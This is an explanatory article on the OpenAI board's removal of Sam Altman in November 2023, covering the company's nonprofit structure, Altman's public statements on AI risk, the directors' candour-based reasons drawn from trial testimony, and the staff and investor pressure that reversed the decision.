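# Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI chief executive in November 2023 and the board's reasons

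## OpenAI's board and Altman's public statements on AI risk

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

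The board that removed Altman did not answer to shareholders. Altman had been warning publicly since 2015 that advanced AI might end humanity, which makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between people who worried about AI and a chief executive who didn't.

### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and other backers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* (Bove, 2023), they meant it as an answer to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. But a charity cannot sell shares, and training large AI models costs more than donors were likely to give. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the charity. Investors could take profits up to a cap, which was 100 times their stake for the first investors. Anything beyond the cap would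 go to the charity. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, the last time reportedly $10 billion.

The charity, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled a for-profit company. That company controlled both the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, and a holding company through which employees and investors held their interests. The holding company had a majority stake in the operating business, and Microsoft had a minority stake. The charity's directors therefore had the final say over the business, even though investors owned most of it.

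Altman explained the purpose of OpenAI's structure to senators in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023): "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." Each director owed a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) to the nonprofit's mission, which he described as safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is "broadly beneficial". AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The for-profit arm could make money, subject to the mission.

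This duty was unusual for the directors of a company that investors valued at about $80 billion by October 2023. Directors who dismiss a successful chief executive and frighten off investors ordinarily have to justify the loss to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had to justify it by the mission. They could in principle have let the business shrink, or even fail, if they honestly judged that the mission required it.

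The arrangement's practical value was already in doubt before November. Altman told the senators that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI. Bove, drawing on documents that colleagues at *Fortune* had seen, reported that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until OpenAI had paid back the investment and more. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who testified beside Altman, called OpenAI "largely beholden to Microsoft". These accounts can all be true, since Altman was describing voting control while Bove and Marcus were describing OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft.

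OpenAI's bylaws, in force since January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The rule did not require the majority to tell the other directors first. It applied to Altman because he was a director, and the board could also dismiss him as chief executive. Microsoft had no board seat and therefore no vote.

### The six directors

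By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI and had helped found it: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who were not employees and held no equity in the company. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University institute that studies technology and national security.

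The board had six directors, so removing Altman required a majority of four. The three independent directors needed one of the founders to vote with them, and Sutskever did.

Three directors left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Had all three stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four who acted in November would have been one vote short of a majority. Nobody knows how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted, and the four would have needed only one of them. Two departures would also have been enough to give the four a majority, since the board would then have had seven members.

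Altman assured the Senate in written testimony that the board "remains majority independent". The departures left independent directors with half the seats by November.

### What Altman had said about AI risk

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. That month he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog. The post called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He worried that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal would, without malice, take resources people were using and get rid of the people, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also thought that self-improving software might progress slowly for years and then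 very fast, so he could not say whether the danger was ten or a hundred years away. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it was surely distant.

Within days, and nine months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman published a follow-up, *Machine intelligence, part 2*. It asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and proposed a new agency to do so in the United States. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the post on 6 March. Under Altman's proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some checkpoint, the government might require developers to work on computers with no outside connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code. He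 was not optimistic that these measures would prevent anything except accidents. He also wanted rules with "minimal drag on innovation", and hoped that regulation would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys.

Altman could also be flippant about AI risk. At a conference in June 2015, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

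Altman's best-known remark of 2023 comes from a public interview in San Francisco on 12 January, some weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Asked by an audience member for his best and worst cases for AI, he said the best was so good that describing it made you sound crazy, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us". According to a machine transcript of the event, StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he went straight on to say, in a passage usually left out when the line is quoted, that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse of a very powerful system, and that it was not as if the AI would wake up and decide to be evil. He thought it "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work", alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He then said that work on safety and work on making models more capable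 were "almost the same thing", because progress on each had helped the other.

That last view put him at odds with many people who studied the problem for a living. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one commenter agreed that misuse would do more of the harm at first but found the way Altman discussed the risk of misaligned systems "generally dismissive and annoying". A sharper objection in the same discussion was that what matters is how safe a system is once it reaches a given level of ability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't make it safer. Altman was plainly alarmed about AI in some sense, but that doesn't mean he agreed with other alarmed people about what to do next.

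OpenAI made much of this stated policy in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay noted that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious, but said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". The company planned to release each stronger system in turn, so that society could adjust while mistakes would still do little harm, and to grow more cautious as the systems approached AGI. The essay said that laboratories like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. "At some point", it added, it might be important to have outside review before training began, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It gave no date or measure for that point. It also said that stopping AGI for good was neither possible nor desirable. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the company's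 structure as a safeguard, because the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and, if safety required it, cancel OpenAI's obligations to its shareholders.

On 16 May Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he suggested that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. He was firmer later, when a senator asked the witnesses which reforms they would make, and said he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale, with the power to revoke licences. SecurityWeek reported that he wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape their developer's control. He also said that before releasing any new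 system, OpenAI tested it extensively and brought in outside experts for detailed reviews and independent audits, and that it had spent more than six months on such work before releasing GPT-4, then its most advanced model.

One exchange at that hearing has drawn much comment. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read Altman his own 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that it might refer to the effect on jobs, and called that his own biggest nightmare. Altman replied by talking about employment, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that better jobs would come. He passed up the chance to say that he had meant extinction, which can make his answer look evasive, but he was responding to the question as Blumenthal had framed it.

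OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days later, made the most detailed proposal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote it and thanked Toner, among others, for her help, so four of the six people on the November board had some hand in it. By superintelligence they meant systems far more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields. For efforts above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, they wanted an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This authority would be able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also raised the idea that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a fixed rate per year.

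In the same essay, they wrote that companies and open-source projects working below the threshold should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and that the risks of existing systems felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The reach of the strict rules therefore depended almost entirely on where the threshold lay, and neither the testimony nor the essay gave a number for it. These rules seem to have been meant for machines nobody had built yet, not for OpenAI's products at the time. That position is equally consistent with a sincere fear of superintelligence and with a company's wish to keep selling GPT-4 without a licence.

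On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not propose any specific law. Altman and Sutskever both signed it.

In June 2023, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Altman why the public should trust him with so much power. He answered that it shouldn't trust any one person. Without being asked about it, he pointed to OpenAI's board, which had the power to remove him. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important."

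That autumn Altman continued to take part in public discussion of AI risk while promoting OpenAI's products. At the start of November he attended the AI Safety Summit, which the British government had called to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. On 6 November, at OpenAI's first developer conference, he announced GPT-4 Turbo and a way for customers to build their own versions of ChatGPT. On 16 November, the day before the board removed him, he spoke at a business summit held alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in San Francisco. He said that current models did not need heavy regulation and that the next couple of generations probably wouldn't either, but that the world might want collective supervision once a single model could do the work of a whole company or country.

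Altman's later statements moved further from the ones he made in 2023. Testifying before the Senate again in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* attributes this reversal mainly to Altman representing his business and fitting the prevailing mood. Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old, but acknowledged that the hearing had a different subject. The directors could not have known any of this in November 2023, and a change of position in 2025 is weak evidence of what Altman believed two years earlier.

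### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Much of what the participants have since said about the removal comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company and its leaders, accusing them of abandoning its founding charitable purpose. Several people central to the removal testified, some at the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026 and some in depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Sutskever gave his deposition in October 2025. The court dismissed the case on 18 May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late. It did not rule on the merits, so no court has decided whose account of November 2023 is right.

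## The directors' reasons for removing Altman

### The announcement

The board gave its public reason in one sentence of an announcement that OpenAI (2023) posted on its website on 17 November. The directors said that a "deliberative review process" had led them to conclude that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They also said they no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive, and Brockman would no longer chair the board but would remain an employee.

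The directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about. They gave no example or date, and readers couldn't tell whether they were worried about AI safety, money or something personal. Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Altman testified in 2026 that the directors told him only that he hadn't been consistently candid, and wouldn't explain why. In another statement two days after the announcement, quoted in Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, the directors complained that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again they gave no example.

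The charge was thin, but if true, it was reason enough to remove Altman. Directors who don't work at a company learn about it mainly from its chief executive. If he leaves things out, they will approve plans they would otherwise have questioned, and they may never find out that they should have asked. McCauley testified at the trial that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

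David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that one of its most important tasks is to choose and judge the chief executive. He called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Schizer was answering questions that assumed facts Musk's side still had to prove, so his opinion supports the general principle but isn't evidence of what Altman did.

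OpenAI's directors had less evidence to judge by than most boards. A company's shareholders can at least watch its profits, but no such figure shows whether a laboratory is developing AGI for everyone's benefit. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Directors in that position have to ask the people who built the model and be able to trust their answers.

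### How Sutskever built the case

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. In his deposition he rejected the word "planning", because removal hadn't been feasible for most of that year. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the departures of 2023. This can look like plotting, but a director might also wait if he believed that the chief executive was dishonest and had most of the board on his side.

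Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her and described serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors. He said he told them what he thought of Altman before he wrote anything down, and that they were concerned. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three together, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Murati. Reuters quotes him as saying that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

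Reuters reported that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* put it at months. His deposition fits the shorter period better, because he described considering Altman's removal for at least a year and then preparing a document at the directors' request.

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent two memos, one on Altman and one on Brockman, only to the independent directors. He used disappearing emails because he feared a leak. Asked why he hadn't sent Altman the memo about him, Sutskever said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

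The memo on Altman ran to 52 pages, as Sutskever confirmed in his deposition. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had reviewed both memos for *The New Yorker*, wrote of some seventy pages of workplace messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text. The larger figure appears to include everything that Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled, on Brockman as well as Altman. Some of the images were taken with a phone, apparently so that nothing would show up on company devices.

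On the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. The examples that followed vary considerably in strength. One was that Altman had told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of this because he took part in those conversations.

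Another example concerned Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. He testified that he thought the conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. The episode was at least three years old, and it shows a chief executive avoiding a decision, which is a fault but hard to describe as lying.

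Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, a claim he had heard from Murati. Altman has always denied that Y Combinator fired him. Paul Graham, its co-founder, has said publicly that he and his colleagues only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, but Farrow and Marantz reported that Graham privately attributed Altman's departure to the partners' mistrust of him. The memo also covered alleged retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman, and what Altman had told her about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

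Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive document. They described what Sutskever and Amodei had each collected as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", a phrase highlighted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The directors' argument was also about accumulation.

### The four who voted

On 16 November, the day before the announcement, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

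Sutskever, who dealt with Altman every day, confirmed at the trial that he had described Altman as lying and setting executives against each other. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever complained in his memo that this behavior was costing the company trust and productivity. He thought it was especially serious because of what OpenAI was trying to build. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, and in 2023 he told another director that Altman shouldn't be the person with "his finger on the button". In the deposition, he said that when he sent the memo, he had thought termination was the right response.

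Toner described the reason as "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, gives her fuller list: Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to board oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes, and concerns about his management raised by two members of his inner team, Sutskever and Murati.

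The directors' case didn't depend on any one incident. They could have accepted an innocent explanation for each and still concluded that there were too many to explain. This made the case difficult to answer, since Altman might have cleared up three incidents and left the directors no less convinced. The strength of the case therefore depends largely on how many of the incidents happened as the directors believed.

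Toner had set out much of this two years before the jury heard it. In May 2024 she gave a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the removal. She disputed the theory, popular in the first weeks, that a technical advance had frightened the board, and blamed repeated dishonesty by Altman. The same month, she and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately told the board that Altman had cultivated a "toxic culture of lying". They described OpenAI's board as an experiment in whether an AI company could govern itself under pressure for profit, and concluded that the experiment had failed and that governments would have to regulate.

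McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, said in her video deposition that the directors had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior staff were reporting. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour and said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." In her account, people at the company were copying Altman's lying, which created "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit" (Field and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). The directors were hearing all this when, she believed, the stakes for AI safety were about to rise sharply.

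The closest thing to an itemised list of reasons is in McCauley's deposition. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* published an excerpt in which a lawyer named six matters and asked whether each had contributed to the decision. McCauley agreed that all six had. Three concerned safety reviews of OpenAI's models. The others were Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board, the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board, and a false statement about what McCauley had said of Toner. Because the lawyer chose the wording and McCauley mostly answered "yes", the list is good evidence of what counted for her but poor evidence of how much each item counted.

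D'Angelo has said the least about why he voted as he did. According to other people's testimony, he played a large part in the events: he was probably the one who asked Sutskever for screenshots, he made the enquiries that uncovered Altman's role in an investment fund, and Altman had tried to get him off the board that spring. These facts suggest that he shared Toner's and McCauley's concern about candour, but they would also fit a director with a personal reason to resent Altman. He was the only one of the four to keep his seat after Altman came back, but this doesn't favour either explanation.

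### Murati's account of Altman's management

Murati had no vote, but the directors relied on her heavily. The jury watched her recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she worried that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Sutskever had made much the same complaint in his memo. Murati also said that Altman was "creating chaos", was sometimes deceptive with her and others, set executives against one another and undermined her in her job.

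Murati had written down these complaints more than a year before the removal. Field describes a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. In it she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because she kept hearing them from other people. She also objected that he would complain that some area was failing and, in the same conversation, tell her he might be wrong because he didn't know what was going on there.

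Murati, the chief technology officer, called her concerns "completely management related". She could think Altman chaotic and two-faced and still want him to stay, and she later backed his return. But if Altman told two executives opposite things, the directors had to wonder which version he was giving the board.

Altman has offered another explanation for this sort of behaviour, telling *The New Yorker* that he had tended, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". That would explain the Amodei episode rather well, and perhaps why he told Sutskever and Pachocki different things. It is a weaker defence against the complaint in the announcement, because telling directors what they want to hear leaves them badly informed, whatever the motive.

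### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the independent directors were not told beforehand. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She said this didn't surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but it made her believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. In the Business Insider account that Slashdot quotes, Toner instead first learned of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it.

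Zilis, then a director, supported Toner's account. She testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the release "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. She presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and ran the company that made the product. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works at Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But she sent Altman a warm message after his removal, and her account matches that of Toner, who has no such tie to Musk.

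OpenAI's executives may not have thought that launching ChatGPT needed the board's approval. It was a chat interface to a type of model that the company already sold to developers, and the company presented it as a research preview. At the trial, Altman said of the directors' accusations in general, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and added that he wasn't aware of some of the specific ones. Failing to tell the directors about ChatGPT was an omission, not a lie, but the announcement's phrase, "not consistently candid", covers omissions.

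The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies that used AI. Toner said in her deposition that the directors learned Altman owned the fund from an email exchange that D'Angelo started. Founders and investors at a dinner had asked him how the fund worked and whether it put OpenAI's own investors at a disadvantage, so he emailed the board and perhaps some executives to find out.

Toner objected that OpenAI was giving money and its engineers' time to the fund's companies, when the benefit might never come back to OpenAI's investors. She also objected that Altman had not disclosed his interest in the fund, although he sat on the board as someone supposedly without any financial interest in OpenAI.

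Altman's reply is more specific on this than on any other instance. He testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he was its general partner, the party that controls a fund, only temporarily, because he was the one executive without OpenAI equity and putting anyone else in the role would have caused "adverse tax consequences". If that is right, he owned the fund on paper and gained nothing from it, which answers the suspicion of self-enrichment. It doesn't explain why D'Angelo had to learn of the arrangement by asking questions after a dinner. Altman and Brockman had told the board about their investments in Helion, a nuclear fusion company with which OpenAI discussed a deal. Since Altman disclosed that interest, his failure to disclose the fund may have been an oversight, but he would also have known that such interests needed disclosing.

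Field and Lopatto's live notes from the trial give the fund as the primary reason for Altman's removal. Toner's sworn statement that there was no single cause is better evidence than the notes. The fund also isn't among the six matters that McCauley confirmed.

### Altman's attempts to change the board

Several of the directors' complaints concerned the board's membership. According to Toner, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, which gave users access to language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already discussed conflicts at length and agreed that a director must not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models to compete with OpenAI's, and Quora trained no such models.

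When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about it first. She later found that Altman had never tried to resolve the communication problem and had only told D'Angelo that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to take oversight more seriously. Toner held it against Altman that the reason changed when she questioned it, though a chief executive might reasonably worry about a director whose product also promoted a rival's models.

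Toner gave two further examples from Altman's dealings with the board. He proposed a personal campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, while expecting Hurd to return to the board. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told him that it seemed very inappropriate, and he didn't go ahead. He also "contributed" to a deadlock over new directors in late 2023. The board had considered four AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Neither example would justify a dismissal alone, since Altman accepted the directors' advice about Hurd, and wanting business experience on the board of a fast-growing company is ordinary.

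The last dispute, over Toner's paper, involved the plainest allegation of a lie. In October 2023 Toner published a paper criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Altman objected, and so did Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman. Sutskever testified that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to do this, that he and Altman had discussed her leaving the board, and that at one point he had expressed support for the idea.

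But according to the directors, Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave. McCauley denied saying it, and she confirmed under oath that this misrepresentation was among the reasons for removing Altman. One can think Toner was wrong to publish the paper and still object to a chief executive who invents one director's opinion to win over another.

The allegation was also unusually easy for the directors to test. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said, so they didn't need documents or knowledge of AI. It also mattered because without Toner the board would have had five members, three of them OpenAI executives, and the independent directors could no longer have blocked anything the executives agreed on. Altman said in court that he felt badly about the "misunderstandings" with the board. A garbled report of a conversation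 with McCauley could be one, but the directors who compared notes that autumn had stopped accepting that explanation.

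## The case against the removal, and how it was reversed

The four directors had spent weeks discussing their concerns about Altman, but almost everyone else had to judge his removal by a single sentence of explanation. His defenders argued that the board was wrecking OpenAI for reasons it wouldn't give, and that this would leave the company unable to pursue its mission. Most didn't dispute the directors' complaints because they didn't know what the complaints were.

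### Brockman and the first resignations

On the evening of 17 November, Brockman posted a timeline of the day on X. He wrote that Sutskever told Altman of the decision on a video call at about noon and called Brockman within half an hour. Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat and the chair, but that the directors wanted him to stay as an employee. He resigned within hours.

The announcement gave a thin reason for removing Altman but none for demoting Brockman, who in that respect had the better grievance. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a memo criticising Brockman too, but the public did not know about it.

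Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research, resigned the same night, as did the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Pachocki's resignation was awkward for the directors, because Sutskever had written in the Altman memo that Altman had told Pachocki conflicting things. Pachocki may have disagreed, or may have thought it a poor reason to lose Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*.

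### Microsoft's offer to hire everyone

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, got 10 to 15 minutes' notice of the removal. Murati, who had learned of the decision only the night before, phoned Scott and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, just before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". In its first public statement, Microsoft said it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati. By Monday, Nadella was blunter. He told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would want more say in how OpenAI was governed (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

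The board did not have to warn Microsoft before removing Altman, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money. Fortune (2023), citing a Semafor report, wrote on 19 November that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the cash it had promised. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022, and it was unclear whether the company could keep operating without more money.

Microsoft also made plans to hire Altman. On Saturday evening Nadella texted him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whose lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. They would file the papers on Monday morning, and Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". According to GeekWire, Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they stood to lose. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's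 Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) puts the upper limit of the offer at $29 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

This offer supports what is probably the best argument against the removal. The directors could let OpenAI fail if its mission required that, but the same researchers would then have done much the same work at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders and has no duty to humanity. On a podcast with the journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella had described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them and around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about the remark as evidence of control. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, and that if OpenAI imploded, Microsoft would still have its stake in the AI under development. That answer may have helped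 Microsoft in court, but it also shows that the directors could have stopped little by letting OpenAI collapse.

Nadella gave his fullest account under oath on 11 May 2026. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he testified that he had no advance warning and thought a director should have called him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He called the board's handling of the removal "amateur city". He said he had asked directors for specifics and got no clear answer, and he suspected that "jealousies" had played a part. He had wanted to "hang on to the band" and feared that employees would leave en masse for Google, Musk's company xAI or a new venture of Altman's.

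Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. ABC7 News reports that he said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI and that the hiring plan was a contingency. In his deposition he called that plan "definitely not my preferred thing". He may well have meant this, since Microsoft had good reasons to want OpenAI intact. But he didn't need to demand anything once OpenAI's staff could move to Microsoft. Toner testified that Microsoft was a critical, if indirect, player, according to California Insider.

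In an email of 19 November, Microsoft executive Scott blamed the removal on a growing conflict between Sutskever and Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that Altman reduced Sutskever's role in October, so a personal grievance is plausible. It can't be the whole explanation, because three directors who had no job at OpenAI to lose also voted to remove Altman. But those three relied on evidence that Sutskever had assembled, and a grievance could have affected what he included.

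### Investors and the share sale

That weekend, Bloomberg and The Information reported that Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, investment firms with stakes in OpenAI, were pressing for Altman's return. Investors also drew up a list of possible new directors, which reportedly included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

The investors had no vote, but they shared a financial interest with the staff. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and employees expected to sell some of theirs. The removal put that sale in doubt. OpenAI had deliberately arranged for the independent directors to own no shares, so that money wouldn't influence their decisions. But an employee whose savings were mostly in OpenAI shares could reasonably resent directors who put the sale at risk with no money of their own at stake and wouldn't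 explain why. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

### The talks with Anthropic

While Microsoft was preparing its subsidiary, the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever said in his deposition that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, his sister Daniela, its president, and at least one other person. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever said he had been "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

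When the deposition came out, Toner wrote in a post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, that "this part is false." She said she had not brought about the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. According to the same article, Sutskever named her as the person who suggested it, but he actually testified that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, and he couldn't definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger. So they disagree mainly about how the other directors felt on one brief call, which Sutskever was recalling nearly two years later.

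OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest a conflict of interest. She established that Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Toner had also praised Anthropic in her October paper. None of this shows that Toner wanted Altman out for Anthropic's benefit, and Sutskever, who started the process, opposed the merger. But the merger talks made it harder for the directors to claim afterwards that they had only been protecting OpenAI.

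### Emmett Shear and the staff letter

Murati was interim chief executive for two days. She had intended to rehire Altman and Brockman, and had discussed it with D'Angelo. Altman came to OpenAI's office on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, but that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Two other technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, had reportedly turned the job down. Shear promised an inquiry into the removal, which suggests that the board's case hadn't fully satisfied him. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

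Farrow and Marantz report in *The New Yorker* that Altman used his San Francisco house to organise his return, working with lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane urged him to be active on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. The directors said almost nothing in public at this time, so most of what the staff heard came from Altman's side.

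On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Of about 770 employees, 745 eventually signed. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

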